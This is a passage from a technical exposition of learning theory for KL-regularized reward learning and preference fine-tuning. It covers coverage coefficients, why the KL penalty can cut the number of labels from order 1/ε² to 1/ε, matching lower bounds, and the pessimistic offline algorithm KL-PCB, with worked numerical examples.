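with equality when $v$ is proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}\phi$. If the class allows differences in every direction, $D^2(x,a)$ is therefore $\phi(x,a)^\top\Sigma^{-1}\phi(x,a)$. Statisticians call this the leverage score. It is high when a response has features that the training responses rarely show. If the reference policy almost never writes code, for example, a response containing code has high leverage, provided that code is one of the features.

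The formula does not depend on the number of possible responses. The average leverage over the reference policy's responses is the trace of $\Sigma^{-1}\Sigma$, which is $k$, so the maximum is at least $k$. Zhao, Ye and colleagues note that some reference policy brings the maximum down to order $k$. They rely on G-optimal design, the statistical theory of choosing measurements to make the worst prediction as accurate as possible. With 1,000 features, $D^2$ could be about 1,000, even though $C_{\text{all}}$ for 200-token responses is at least $10^{940}$.

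This guarantee holds for a single prompt. With many prompts it needs a further condition, because it assumes a free choice of distribution over feature vectors, whereas the developer chooses only $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and the prompt distribution $d$ is fixed. For example, with two prompts of probability 0.999 and 0.001, and 100 responses to each with unrelated rewards, a tabular model has one feature per prompt-response pair, so $k = 200$. Even if the reference policy is uniform on the rare prompt, the coefficient there is $100/0.001 = 100{,}000$. A coefficient of order $k$ is achievable only if no prompt is both rare and unlike the rest, or if the developer can also choose the training prompts.

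Supervised fine-tuning also does not aim at a good design. $D^2$ is a maximum over all responses, including terrible ones, so a reference policy that keeps it low has to produce bad responses often enough for the learner to estimate their rewards. Keeping $D^{*2}$ low is a weaker requirement. In the linear case, $D^{*2}$ is the trace of $\Sigma^{-1}\Sigma^*$, where $\Sigma^*$ is the feature covariance under the optimal policy. Since $\pi^*$ is at most $C^*$ times $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ everywhere, $\Sigma^*$ is at most $C^*\Sigma$ in every direction, so $D^{*2} \le k\,C^*$. The table's bound of $SA\,C^*$ is the case $k = SA$.

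### Preference labels

Comparisons cannot reveal a constant added to every reward at a prompt, and the optimal policy does not depend on it, but the definition above would count two candidates that differ only by such constants as disagreeing. Zhao, Ye and colleagues therefore allow an offset $b(x)$ for each prompt. With $\Delta = g - h$, the coefficient becomes

$$D^2_{\text{pref}}(x,a) = \sup_{g,h}\;\frac{\big(\Delta(x,a)-b(x)\big)^2}{\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim d}\,\mathrm{Var}_{a'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\Delta(x',a')\big]} .$$

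The variance in the denominator is half the expected square of $\Delta(x',a_1)-\Delta(x',a_2)$ for two independent responses from the reference policy, so it measures how much the two candidates differ on a typical training comparison.

The offset can depend on the pair of candidates and on the prompt, but it must be the same for every response to that prompt. As written, the formula of Zhao, Ji and colleagues chooses the best offset separately for each response, which could cancel any disagreement and make the coefficient zero. A natural common offset is the average of $\Delta$ over the reference policy's responses to the prompt, which Zhao, Ye and colleagues use in the linear case. The coefficient is then the leverage score again, after subtracting the prompt's average feature vector from each response's features, so features that depend only on the prompt, such as its topic, drop out.

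In the tabular case, this choice of offset gives $\frac{1}{d(x)}\big(\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|x)}-1\big)$. For an answer with probability 0.01 to the only prompt, that is 99 instead of 100, a small change. The change is larger when the class gives each prompt its own free constant and otherwise shares structure across prompts. Two candidates that differ only in the constant for prompt $x$ make the rating version at least $1/d(x)$, which is 10,000 when there are 10,000 equally likely prompts. The preference version is unaffected by that pair, so the rating version overstates how hard it is to find a good policy for such a class.

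### Comparison with the probability ratios

The bound $D^{*2}\le SA\,C^*$ is weak for language models because $S$ and $A$ are large. Zhao, Ji and colleagues show that in general neither coefficient bounds the other up to a constant factor. They construct a linear problem in which $D^{*2}$ is of order $k\,C^*$, so the factor of $k$ in the linear bound is sometimes unavoidable. The example of 10,000 unrelated good responses has a similar gap, with $D^{*2}=20{,}000$ and $C^*=2$.

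The paper's example for the opposite direction has three responses. To make it concrete, suppose a student asks about a theorem. One response gives a proof, another gives a worked example, and a third gives both. The reward is the sum of a value for the proof and a value for the worked example. Both true values are 0.5, so the third response has reward 1. The reference policy gives each single-part response 49.95% of the time and the combined response 0.1% of the time. At $\eta \approx 13.8$ the optimal policy gives the combined response half the time, so $C^* = 500$. But labels on the two common responses determine both values, and therefore their sum. The leverage scores are about 2 for the common responses and 4 for the rare one, and $D^{*2}$ is about 3.

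That reduction from 500 to 3 depends on the assumption that the values add. If students find the combined response too long, its reward is lower than the sum, so no candidate in the class is correct, but $D^{*2}$ is still 3. A probability ratio cannot be misleadingly small for this reason, because it does not depend on the reward class.

The KL penalty also affects the two coefficients differently. In the worked example with 100 equally likely answers, if the learner knows that exactly one is right, any two distinct candidate rewards disagree on exactly two answers. Those two answers have total reference probability 0.02, so $D^2(x,a) = 1/0.02 = 50$ at every answer. Without that knowledge, $D^2(x,a)$ would be 100. The last column of the table gives the largest factor by which the average squared disagreement between the true reward and another candidate can grow when responses come from $\pi^*$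 instead of the reference policy.

| $\eta$ | $C^*$ | $D^{*2}$ | Largest actual growth in average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 50 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 60 | 50 | 30 |
| 10 | 99.6 | 50 | 50 |

Both coefficients are upper bounds on the actual growth in error, and either can be the tighter one. At $\eta = 1$ the policy barely moves, so errors barely grow. $C^*$ reflects this, but $D^{*2}$ does not, because it picks the worst pair of candidates separately for each response and then averages. No single wrong estimate can be the worst at every response. In the tabular setting this overestimate matters because $\log N$ already grows with the number of prompt-response pairs, and $D^{*2}$ counts those pairs again. Ji and colleagues avoid the double counting by basing each pair's margin of error on the number of labels for that pair.

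Zhao, Ye and colleagues similarly compare $D^2$ with the local ratio $C_\kappa$. They note that neither condition implies the other, because $D^2$ restricts reward functions and $C_\kappa$ restricts policies.

In simulations, Zhao, Ji and colleagues gave each of 100 responses a random vector of 20 features and compared three reference policies, one uniform and two that each put at least 90% of their probability on the worst responses. With a KL penalty, the suboptimality of the learned policies differed consistently between the three, which shows that coverage matters. But changing the reference policy changes $C^*$ and $D^{*2}$ together, so the results cannot show which coefficient better predicts suboptimality.

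### What a developer could estimate

$D^2(x,a)$ depends on the reward class, the prompts and the reference policy's responses, but not on labels, so a developer could in principle estimate it before paying raters. When there are few distinct prompts and responses, the developer can estimate the table's coefficient as $n/N(x,a)$, where $N(x,a)$ is the number of times the pair appears among $n$ samples. Ji and colleagues prove that, with high probability, no count falls short of its expected value by more than a logarithmic factor (treating a count of zero as one). Counting doesn't work for long responses because almost every count is 0 or 1.

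With linear rewards, the developer can average $\phi\phi^\top$ over the dataset, add a small multiple of the identity matrix to make the result invertible, and compute leverage scores. Zhao, Ji and colleagues tested their algorithm with linear features on MNIST, which has 60,000 images of handwritten digits. The prompt is an image and the response is one of ten digits, so a table with one entry per image-digit pair would have 600,000 entries. They instead took ten numbers describing each image from the hidden layer of a classifier and combined them with the chosen digit, which gave 100 features and a 100-by-100 covariance matrix. They compared a uniform reference policy with one that gave the digit 0 more than half the time. The resulting losses differed considerably when there were few labels, and the gap shrank as the number of labels grew.

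Neural-network rewards have no such formula. Zhao, Ji and colleagues say that heuristics can approximate the coefficient efficiently, citing three papers, including the one by Xiong and colleagues. One simple approach is to train several reward models on the same data and compare their disagreement at a new response with their typical disagreement on the training responses. This can only underestimate $D^2(x,a)$, since the definition takes the worst pair of reward functions in the whole class and the developer has only a handful of models. Models with the same architecture may also agree on an unfamiliar response because they share a bias, which would make it look well covered.

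$D^{*2}$ is harder to estimate because it averages over the responses of $\pi^*$, which depends on the unknown reward. A developer can average over the trained policy's responses instead, but that policy gives too much weight to responses whose estimated reward is too high.

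## Why the KL penalty can cut the number of labels from 1/ε² to 1/ε

A coverage coefficient converts the reward error on the training data into the reward error under a new policy. The number of labels also depends on how much suboptimality that error causes. The early proofs for KL-regularized fine-tuning treated suboptimality as proportional to the error. Zhao, Ye and colleagues showed that it is at most a multiple of the squared error, so a much rougher reward estimate is enough when $\varepsilon$ is small.

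As before, $\Delta = \hat R - R$ is the error in the estimated reward, and the learned policy $\hat\pi$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{\eta\hat R}$. All averages below also run over prompts drawn from $d$.

### The older argument

Write $\hat J$ for the penalized objective with the estimate $\hat R$ in place of the true reward. For any policy, $J(\pi) = \hat J(\pi) - \mathbb{E}_\pi\Delta$, so

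$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\Delta \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\Delta \;-\; \big[\hat J(\hat\pi) - \hat J(\pi^*)\big].$$

The bracket is never negative, because $\hat\pi$ is the best policy for the estimated reward. Xiong and colleagues work it out exactly: it is $\frac1\eta\,\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\hat\pi)$. The older argument drops it and bounds the other two terms by their absolute values:

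$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}|\Delta| + \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}|\Delta| .$$

If neither $\hat\pi$ nor $\pi^*$ exceeds $C$ times the reference policy at any response, then each term is at most $C\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}|\Delta| \le C\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Delta^2}$. With $n$ labels, the average squared error on the data is of order $\log N/n$, so the suboptimality is of order $C\sqrt{\log N/n}$. Reaching suboptimality $\varepsilon$ therefore takes on the order of $C^2\log N/\varepsilon^2$ labels.

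One factor of $C$ is easy to remove by taking the square root first, which gives $\mathbb{E}_\pi|\Delta| \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_\pi\Delta^2} \le \sqrt{C\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Delta^2}$ and reduces the number of labels to order $C\log N/\varepsilon^2$. The $1/\varepsilon^2$ remains, and it also appears in the guarantee of Xiong and colleagues for rewards linear in $k$ features, which Zhao, Ji and colleagues convert into a count of order $k/\varepsilon^2$.

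Without a penalty, this rate cannot be improved, because any guarantee about the plain reward needs at least order $1/\varepsilon^2$ labels, as Zhao, Ji and colleagues note. The older results give the same order with the penalty, but they are only upper bounds, so they left open whether the penalty reduces the number of labels needed.

### The error enters twice

The closed form of $\pi^*$ gives the suboptimality exactly, as $\frac1\eta\,\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, and a small example shows how far the older bound is from this value. The example has one prompt with two responses, a uniform reference policy and $\eta = 2$. The true rewards are 0.75 and 0.25, so the optimal policy gives the better response with probability $\sigma(2\times 0.5) \approx 0.731$. The learner overestimates the better response's reward and estimates the other correctly.

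| Error in the better response's reward | Probability of the better response under $\hat\pi$ | Suboptimality | Older bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.802 | 0.0069 | 0.31 |
| 0.1 | 0.769 | 0.0018 | 0.15 |
| 0.05 | 0.750 | 0.0005 | 0.07 |

Halving the error halves the older bound but cuts the true suboptimality to about a quarter. At an error of 0.2, the older bound is already 45 times the true suboptimality, and this ratio grows as the error shrinks.

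It is tempting to blame the KL term that the older argument throws away. That term turns out to be a minor loss. Taking the logarithm of $\hat\pi/\pi^*$ and averaging it under each policy gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\Delta - \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\Delta \;=\; \tfrac1\eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\hat\pi)\big],$$

and for small errors the two divergences are nearly equal. Dropping one of them only about doubles the bound, to 0.014 in the first row of the table. The damage comes from the next step, which bounds $\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\Delta$ and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\Delta$ separately, as if the two policies had nothing to do with each other. In fact $\hat\pi$ is close to $\pi^*$ when $\Delta$ is small, and most of the two averages cancels. The error matters once through how far it moves the policy and again through how much value each unit of movement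 costs.

Without the penalty, a small error in the estimated rewards can change the policy abruptly. Suppose two responses have true rewards of 0.51 and 0.50, and the learner overestimates the second by 0.02. An unpenalized learner switches entirely to the worse response and loses 0.01. With the penalty at $\eta = 2$, the learner shifts its probabilities by about one percentage point and loses about 0.0001.

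### Deriving the quadratic bound

Zhao, Ye and colleagues prove the quadratic bound by following the policy as the reward estimate moves from the truth to $\hat R$. Fix a prompt. For $t$ between 0 and 1, let $\pi_t$ be the policy proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{\eta(R+t\Delta)}$, so that $\pi_0 = \pi^*$ and $\pi_1 = \hat\pi$. The logarithm of its normalizing constant is the log-partition function:

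$$A(t) = \log\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{\eta(R+t\Delta)}\big].$$

Its derivatives are averages under $\pi_t$:

$$A'(t) = \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}\Delta, \qquad A''(t) = \eta^2\,\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_t}(\Delta).$$

Let $G(t)$ be the suboptimality of $\pi_t$ at this prompt. Since $\log(\pi_t/\pi^*) = \eta t\Delta - A(t) + A(0)$, averaging under $\pi_t$ and dividing by $\eta$ gives

$$G(t) = \tfrac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_t\,\|\,\pi^*) = \tfrac1\eta\big[\,t\,A'(t) - A(t) + A(0)\,\big].$$

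When we differentiate, the two terms in $A'(t)$ cancel, which leaves

$$G'(t) = \tfrac{t}{\eta}\,A''(t) = \eta\,t\,\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_t}(\Delta).$$

This cancellation is the reason for the fast rate: the first-order effect of the error is zero at the optimum. Since $G(0) = 0$, the mean value theorem says that $G(1) = \eta\,s\,\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_s}(\Delta)$ for some $s$ between 0 and 1. The same argument works after averaging over prompts, with one $s$ for all of them. A variance is at most the average square, so

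$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \eta\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim d,\,a\sim\pi_s}\big[\Delta(x,a)^2\big].$$

Zhao, Ye and colleagues also state an equality that omits the factor $s$, although their proof includes it. The omission does not affect the inequality. Integrating $G'$ instead of using the mean value theorem replaces $\eta s$ with $\eta/2$, though the intermediate policy may be different.

In the two-response example, the bound is 0.061 for an error of 0.2 and 0.015 for an error of 0.1. It shrinks at the right rate, by about a factor of four when the error halves, but it is still eight or nine times too large, mostly because the last step replaces the variance with the average square.

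Unlike the final inequality, the variance form shows that an error that is the same for every response to a prompt does not make the learned policy worse, which fits the fact that adding a constant to the rewards does not change $\pi^*$. It also shows that there is little to learn under a very strong penalty. A learner who estimates the same reward for every response ends up with the reference policy, and the variance of its error is at most $1/4$ because the true rewards lie in $[0,1]$. The reference policy is therefore at most $\eta/8$ below the optimum. If $\eta = 0.08$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, then $\eta/8 = \varepsilon$ and the developer needs no labels.

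### What this does to the label count

Suppose the average squared error under $\pi_s$ is at most $C$ times its average on the data. Then the suboptimality is of order $\eta\,C\log N/n$, so reaching $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $\eta\,C\log N/\varepsilon$ labels. Ignoring constants, this is smaller than the better version of the older count, $C\log N/\varepsilon^2$, by a factor of $1/(\eta\varepsilon)$, which is 20 at $\eta = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$.

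At $\eta = 33$, roughly the setting Ziegler and colleagues used for summaries of Reddit posts, the KL penalty reduces the number of labels only by a factor of three when $\varepsilon = 0.01$. At $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the older $1/\varepsilon^2$ count is smaller. Both arguments are valid, so the learner can use whichever gives the lower count. The two counts are equal at $\varepsilon = 1/\eta$.

Zhao, Ye and colleagues make a similar comparison using the local ratio $C_\kappa$ of Song and colleagues. They get order $\eta\,C_\kappa/\varepsilon$, while Song and colleagues get order $C_\kappa^2/\varepsilon^2$.

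They were the first to prove a $1/\varepsilon$ rate for KL-regularized contextual bandits, but Ji and colleagues credit the first such rate under a penalty of this type to a 2023 paper by Tiapkin and colleagues on maximum-entropy exploration. Adopting the penalized objective is not enough to prove the fast rate, since the earlier results that *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) collects for this objective include both $1/\varepsilon^2$ and $1/\varepsilon$.

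### A lower bound, and where the rate switches

Could a cleverer method do better than $1/\varepsilon$? Zhao, Ye and colleagues prove that it could not. For any $\eta > 4$ and $\varepsilon < 1/256$, and for any algorithm, there is a problem on which the algorithm needs at least order

$$\min\Big(\frac{\eta}{\varepsilon},\;\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\Big)\,\log N$$

labels. They prove the same bound for preference labels.

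The hard problem has $M$ equally likely prompts with two responses each. At every prompt, one response has average reward $\frac12 + c$ and the other $\frac12$, and the learner does not know which is better. Each label is 0 or 1. There are $2^M$ possible arrangements, so $\log N$ is proportional to $M$. The reference policy is uniform, so even $C_{\text{all}}$ is only 2. The difficulty therefore does not come from responses that the reference policy rarely gives.

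With $n$ labels, each prompt gets about $n/M$. Telling apart two averages that differ by $c$ takes order $1/c^2$ labels, so if $n/M$ is much smaller than that, the learner is close to guessing. On a constant fraction of prompts, it will give the better response at most half the time. At each of those prompts it loses at least as much as the uniform policy does, which simplifies to

$$\tfrac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\text{uniform}\,\|\,\pi^*) = \tfrac1\eta\,\log\cosh\!\big(\tfrac{\eta c}{2}\big).$$

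The function $\log\cosh v$ is about $v^2/2$ when $v$ is small and about $v$ when $v$ is large. If $\eta c$ is small, the loss is about $\eta c^2/8$. Setting this loss equal to $\varepsilon$ makes $c^2$ proportional to $\varepsilon/\eta$, so the learner needs on the order of $\eta/\varepsilon$ labels per prompt. If $\eta c$ is large, the loss is about $c/2$. Setting it equal to $\varepsilon$ makes $c$ proportional to $\varepsilon$, so the learner needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ labels per prompt.

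The two expressions in the lower bound are equal at $\varepsilon = 1/\eta$. The proof switches between them at $\varepsilon = 1/(64\eta)$, which differs only by a constant factor. Zhao, Ye and colleagues therefore claim the $1/\varepsilon$ rate only when $\varepsilon$ is sufficiently small. This can be a strict requirement when the penalty is weak. At $\eta = 100$, even the larger of these two thresholds is 0.01.

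If a developer fixes $\eta$ and collects more labels, suboptimality first falls like $1/\sqrt n$, until it is around $1/\eta$, and then like $1/n$. Ji and colleagues prove this in the tabular setting and call it a phase transition. They attribute it to the shape of the objective. Under a strong penalty, the KL term dominates and its curvature gives the fast rate, but the learner has to estimate the rewards of all the responses accurately, since each error adds to the suboptimality. Under a weak penalty, the problem is much like ordinary reward maximization, where finding one of the best responses is enough.

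The same switch occurs in multi-step problems, to which Zhao, Ye and colleagues had only hoped to extend their techniques. Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, studies a learner who knows the rewards but not how actions lead from one situation to the next. With $K$ situation-action pairs and an effective horizon of $H$ steps, the number of samples needed is, up to logarithmic factors and for small enough $\varepsilon$, of order

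$$\frac{K H^3}{\varepsilon\,\max\{\varepsilon,\,1/\eta\}} .$$

The KL identity also carries over, so a policy's suboptimality is $1/\eta$ times the discounted sum of its KL divergences from $\pi^*$ at the states it visits.

Liu also checked the switch in simulation, on a small problem with an effective horizon of 40 and four penalty strengths. The loss fell like $1/\sqrt n$ and then like $1/n$, where $n$ now counts samples per situation-action pair. After rescaling, the four curves fell onto a single curve. Between 100 and 30 million samples per pair, the loss stayed within a factor of 3.6 of the formula. This is good evidence that the two rates are not artefacts of the proofs, but it tells us nothing about coverage, since Liu's learner can sample any situation and action.

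### Penalized value and raw reward

The 1/ε rate applies to the penalized value, which is the reward minus the KL penalty. A developer who uses the penalty only as a means to higher reward does not get this rate for the reward itself.

To see why, fix a prompt and write $p$ for $m(x)$, the reference policy's total probability on the best responses, whose reward is $R_{\max}$. Since $Z(x)$ is at least $p\,e^{\eta R_{\max}}$, the penalized value of $\pi^*$ satisfies

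$$\tfrac1\eta\log Z(x) \;\ge\; R_{\max} - \frac{\log(1/p)}{\eta}.$$

A policy's raw reward is never less than its penalized value, so $\pi^*$ falls short of the best possible reward by at most $\log(1/p)/\eta$. Setting $\eta = \log(1/p)/\varepsilon$ makes this shortfall at most $\varepsilon$.

In the worst case, $\eta$ can't be much smaller. Suppose every other response has a reward $g = \log(1/p)/\eta$ below the best. Then $\pi^*$ gives them almost half its probability when $p$ is small, and the shortfall is about $g/2$. With $p = 0.01$ and a target of $\varepsilon = 0.05$, $\eta = 92$ is always enough, while $\eta = 46$ is barely enough in this example. At $\eta = 33$, the same construction gives a shortfall of about 0.07.

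Now put this into the fast label count. To get within $\varepsilon$ in raw reward, the learner can take $\eta = 2\log(1/p)/\varepsilon$ and aim for a penalized suboptimality of $\varepsilon/2$. The count $\eta\,C\log N/\varepsilon$ becomes, up to constants,

$$\frac{\log(1/p)\;C\log N}{\varepsilon^2} .$$

The count is again of order $1/\varepsilon^2$, with an extra logarithm. Equivalently, a penalty this weak puts $\varepsilon$ above $1/\eta$ (as long as $p$ is not close to 1), where the fast rate does not apply. Liu makes the same point for multi-step problems with a uniform reference policy. There the penalty strength has to be about $\varepsilon/(H\log A)$ for $A$ actions, and the count returns to that of the unpenalized problem.

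Some problems are easier. In the worked example, where the right answer has reward 1 and the others 0, the optimal policy at $\eta = 10$ is right 99.6% of the time, although the general bound on its shortfall is 0.46. A moderate $\eta$ is enough to exploit large differences in reward, but these differences are also easy to learn without a penalty, so such problems do not show an advantage for the penalized objective.

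The fast rate does not carry over to raw reward even when $\eta$ is fixed. By Pinsker's inequality, if $\hat\pi$ has penalized suboptimality $\varepsilon$, its raw reward can be up to $\sqrt{\eta\varepsilon/2}$ lower than that of $\pi^*$. The worked example comes very close to this limit. At $\eta = 5$, a policy that is right 45% of the time instead of 60% loses 0.15 in reward but only 0.009 in penalized value. To guarantee a raw loss of at most $\delta$ relative to $\pi^*$, the learner must aim for $\varepsilon = 2\delta^2/\eta$, and the number of labels at the fast rate becomes order $\eta^2\,C\log N/\delta^2$.

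The benefit of the fast rate therefore depends on why the developer uses a penalty. Ziegler and colleagues wanted varied outputs and a model that stayed where the learned reward was trustworthy. If $\eta$ is set for such reasons and stays fixed as labels accumulate, penalized value is a reasonable target and the developer does need fewer labels. If the developer weakens the penalty as the reward estimate improves, $\eta$ grows and this reduction disappears.

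### The error has to be small under a policy that generated no data

The quadratic bound uses the error under the intermediate policy $\pi_s$, but the labels come from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which can be very different. In the worked example at $\eta = 5$, suppose the dataset contains no copy of the right answer and the learner estimates a reward of 0 for every response. The learned policy is then the reference policy. The average squared error on the reference policy's responses is 0.01, and $\eta$ times that is 0.05, less than the learned policy's true suboptimality of 0.17. Policies on the path between $\pi^*$ and the reference give the right answer more often than the reference does, up to 60% of the time, so the same mistake has more weight under $\pi_s$.

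The general cap of $e^\eta$ on the probability ratio also applies to $\pi_s$ if the reward estimate stays in $[0,1]$, but it is uninformative when $\eta$ is large.

A more useful condition is that the error is at most $1/\eta$ at every response. Then $\pi_s$ gives each response at most $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times its probability under $\pi^*$, so data that cover $\pi^*$ also cover $\pi_s$. Zhao, Ye and colleagues show that order $\eta^2 D^2\log N$ labels on the reference policy's responses are enough to meet this condition. But $D^2$ is a maximum over all responses, including those that $\pi^*$ almost never gives, so the condition requires much more than good coverage of the optimal policy.

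Without such accuracy, good coverage of $\pi^*$ alone may not help. Suppose that every answer to a prompt has an average reward of 0.5, so the reference policy is already optimal and $C^* = 1$. Suppose also that one answer has reference probability 0.0001, so it appears about once among 10,000 labels. If labels are 0 or 1, a single label for this answer is 1 half the time, and a learner that estimates each answer's reward separately will then estimate its reward as 1. At $\eta = 20$, the learned policy gives this answer 69% of the time. The policy's average reward is still 0.5, but the KL penalty reduces its value to about 0.21. A learner with a fixed dataset can prevent this through pessimism, by lowering its estimates for responses it has rarely seen. A learner that can collect more labels can instead sample from the learned policy, where the overrated answer appears often enough to correct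 its estimate.

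## Learning from a fixed dataset

When every label is on a response from the reference policy, the learner cannot collect more labels to check an answer that looks better than it is. In the last example, a single lucky label on a rare answer was enough to ruin the policy. Zhao, Ji and colleagues designed an algorithm, KL-PCB (KL-regularized pessimistic contextual bandits), that guards against lucky labels by subtracting a margin of error from every estimated reward. It needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ labels, and the data have to cover only $\pi^*$ well.

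### The algorithm

The learner starts with $n$ rated responses, a reward class that contains the true reward, and the reference policy. KL-PCB then takes four steps.

1. Fit the ratings by least squares. This picks the candidate $\bar R$ in the class with the smallest total squared error on the data.
2. Compute a margin of error for each prompt and response, $\Gamma(x,a) = \beta\,D(x,a)$. Here $D(x,a)$ is the square root of the reward-error coefficient, and for a finite class $\beta^2$ is about $43\log(2N/\delta)/n$, where $\delta$ is the probability of failure that the learner accepts.
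3. Subtract the margin to get the pessimistic estimate $\hat R = \bar R - \Gamma$.
4. Output the policy proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{\eta\hat R}$.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error bound given with the definition of the coefficient guarantees that $\bar R$ is within $\Gamma$ of the true reward for all prompts and responses simultaneously. When this bound holds, the pessimistic estimate never exceeds the true reward and is at most $2\Gamma$ below it.

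The learner can run this method without knowing $C^*$ or $D^{*2}$, but it needs $D(x,a)$, which is easy to estimate for linear rewards and hard for neural networks. When the rewards form a table, Ji and colleagues use a simpler margin, $\sqrt{4\log(2SA/\delta)/N(x,a)}$, where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of prompts and responses and $N(x,a)$ is the number of labels for the pair $(x,a)$. A pair with no labels gets an estimate of 0 and a margin of 1.

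The table version can be applied to the lucky label by treating the other answers as one response with 9,999 labels that average 0.5. With $\delta = 0.05$, the margins are about 0.04 for that response and 4.2 for the rare answer, and subtracting them gives estimates of 0.46 and $-3.2$. At $\eta = 20$, the learned policy almost never gives the rare answer and loses about 0.000005 in penalized value, compared with 0.29 without the margins.

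Caution increases the loss when the estimate is already correct. In the worked example at $\eta = 5$, the right answer has reference probability 0.01, and we can treat all the wrong answers as one response. With 10,000 noiseless labels, the right answer has about 100 of them and a margin of 0.42. KL-PCB then gives the right answer 19% of the time, compared with 60% for $\pi^*$, and the loss is about 0.07. Using the average labels without subtracting a margin would recover $\pi^*$ exactly.

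### Why underestimates are safer than overestimates

The quadratic bound from the previous section limits the suboptimality to at most $\eta$ times the average squared error under some intermediate policy $\pi_s$ on the path from $\pi^*$ to the learned policy. Covering $\pi_s$ is difficult because its position on the path is not known in advance, but pessimism removes this difficulty.

As before, write $\Delta = \hat R - R$ for the error, and let $\pi_t$ be the policy proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{\eta(R+t\Delta)}$. Let $M(t)$ be the average of $\Delta^2$ under $\pi_t$. Differentiating gives

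$$M'(t) = \eta\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim d}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}\Delta^3 - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}\Delta^2\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}\Delta\Big],$$

and the bracket is the covariance of $\Delta^2$ and $\Delta$ under $\pi_t$. If $\Delta$ is never positive, a larger $\Delta^2$ always goes with a lower $\Delta$, so the covariance cannot be positive. Zhao, Ji and colleagues prove this as a short lemma about random variables that never exceed zero. $M(t)$ therefore never increases along the path, and its largest value is at $t=0$, where the policy is $\pi^*$.

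Moving from $\pi^*$ to the learned policy takes probability away from the responses whose rewards the learner has underestimated most, so large underestimates matter less and less along the way. Overestimates matter more, because the learned policy shifts probability towards them.

The rest is substitution. Since $|\Delta|$ is at most $2\Gamma$,

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\Delta^2 \;\le\; 4\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\Gamma^2 \;=\; 4\eta\beta^2 D^{*2},$$

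and reaching suboptimality $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $\eta D^{*2}\log N/\varepsilon$ labels. Zhao, Ye and colleagues had the same count with the all-policy coefficient $D^2$ in place of $D^{*2}$.

$D^{*2}$ can be much smaller than $D^2$. Suppose a prompt has two good answers, each with reference probability of about 0.5 and reward 1, and a terrible answer with reference probability 0.000001 and reward 0. For a table of rewards, $D^2$ is a million, because the terrible answer hardly ever receives a label. At $\eta = 5$, $D^{*2}$ is about 2.

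Xiong and colleagues had already used pessimism for KL-regularized fine-tuning. They needed only coverage of $\pi^*$, but their sample count was of order $1/\varepsilon^2$. Their proof follows the previous section's older argument, except that $\Delta$ is never positive, so the term $\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\Delta$ can be dropped from the bound, leaving $\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}|\Delta|$. The remaining term doesn't involve the learned policy, but it is first order in the error, so the bound shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. Zhao, Ji and colleagues also need only coverage of $\pi^*$, and they get a faster rate. They extend KL-PCB to preference labels as well, using the version of $D^2$ that ignores a constant added to every reward at a prompt.

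### A lower bound proportional to C*

Could a better algorithm do without coverage of $\pi^*$? Zhao, Ji and colleagues prove that it could not, at least in the worst case. Take any $\eta$ above $4\log 2 \approx 2.8$ and any $C$ between 2 and $e^{\eta/4}$. For every algorithm there is a problem with $C^*\le C$ on which it needs, for small enough $\varepsilon$, at least order

$$\min\Big(\frac{\eta}{\varepsilon},\,\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\Big)\;C\,\log N$$

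labels. The hard problem modifies the one that Zhao, Ye and colleagues used, where the reference policy was uniform over two responses. Here it gives one of the two with probability only $1/C$. That response has an average reward of $\frac12+c$ or $\frac12-c$, and the learner has to find out which at each of $S$ prompts. The other response has a known reward, which they set so that $\pi^*$ chooses between the two about equally often. Only one label in $C$ carries any information, so the learner needs $C$ times as many.

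An earlier lower bound, in a 2025 paper by Foster and colleagues, showed only that the learner needs at least order $C^*$ labels. That bound allowed for an algorithm that needs extra labels for poor coverage only at the start, then learns as fast as if coverage were perfect. The new bound rules this out because $C^*$ multiplies $1/\varepsilon$, so the number of additional labels needed to halve the error on such a problem also scales with $C^*$.

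Problems with a large $C^*$ are not necessarily hard. In the example of the proof and the worked example from the section on reward error, $C^*$ was 500 and $D^{*2}$ was about 3, and KL-PCB needs far fewer labels there than the formula with $C^*$ suggests. The lower bound also does not cover coefficients above $e^{\eta/4}$. This limit is about 3.5 at $\eta = 5$, and covering $C = 100$ requires $\eta \ge 18.4$.

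### The exact count for a table of rewards

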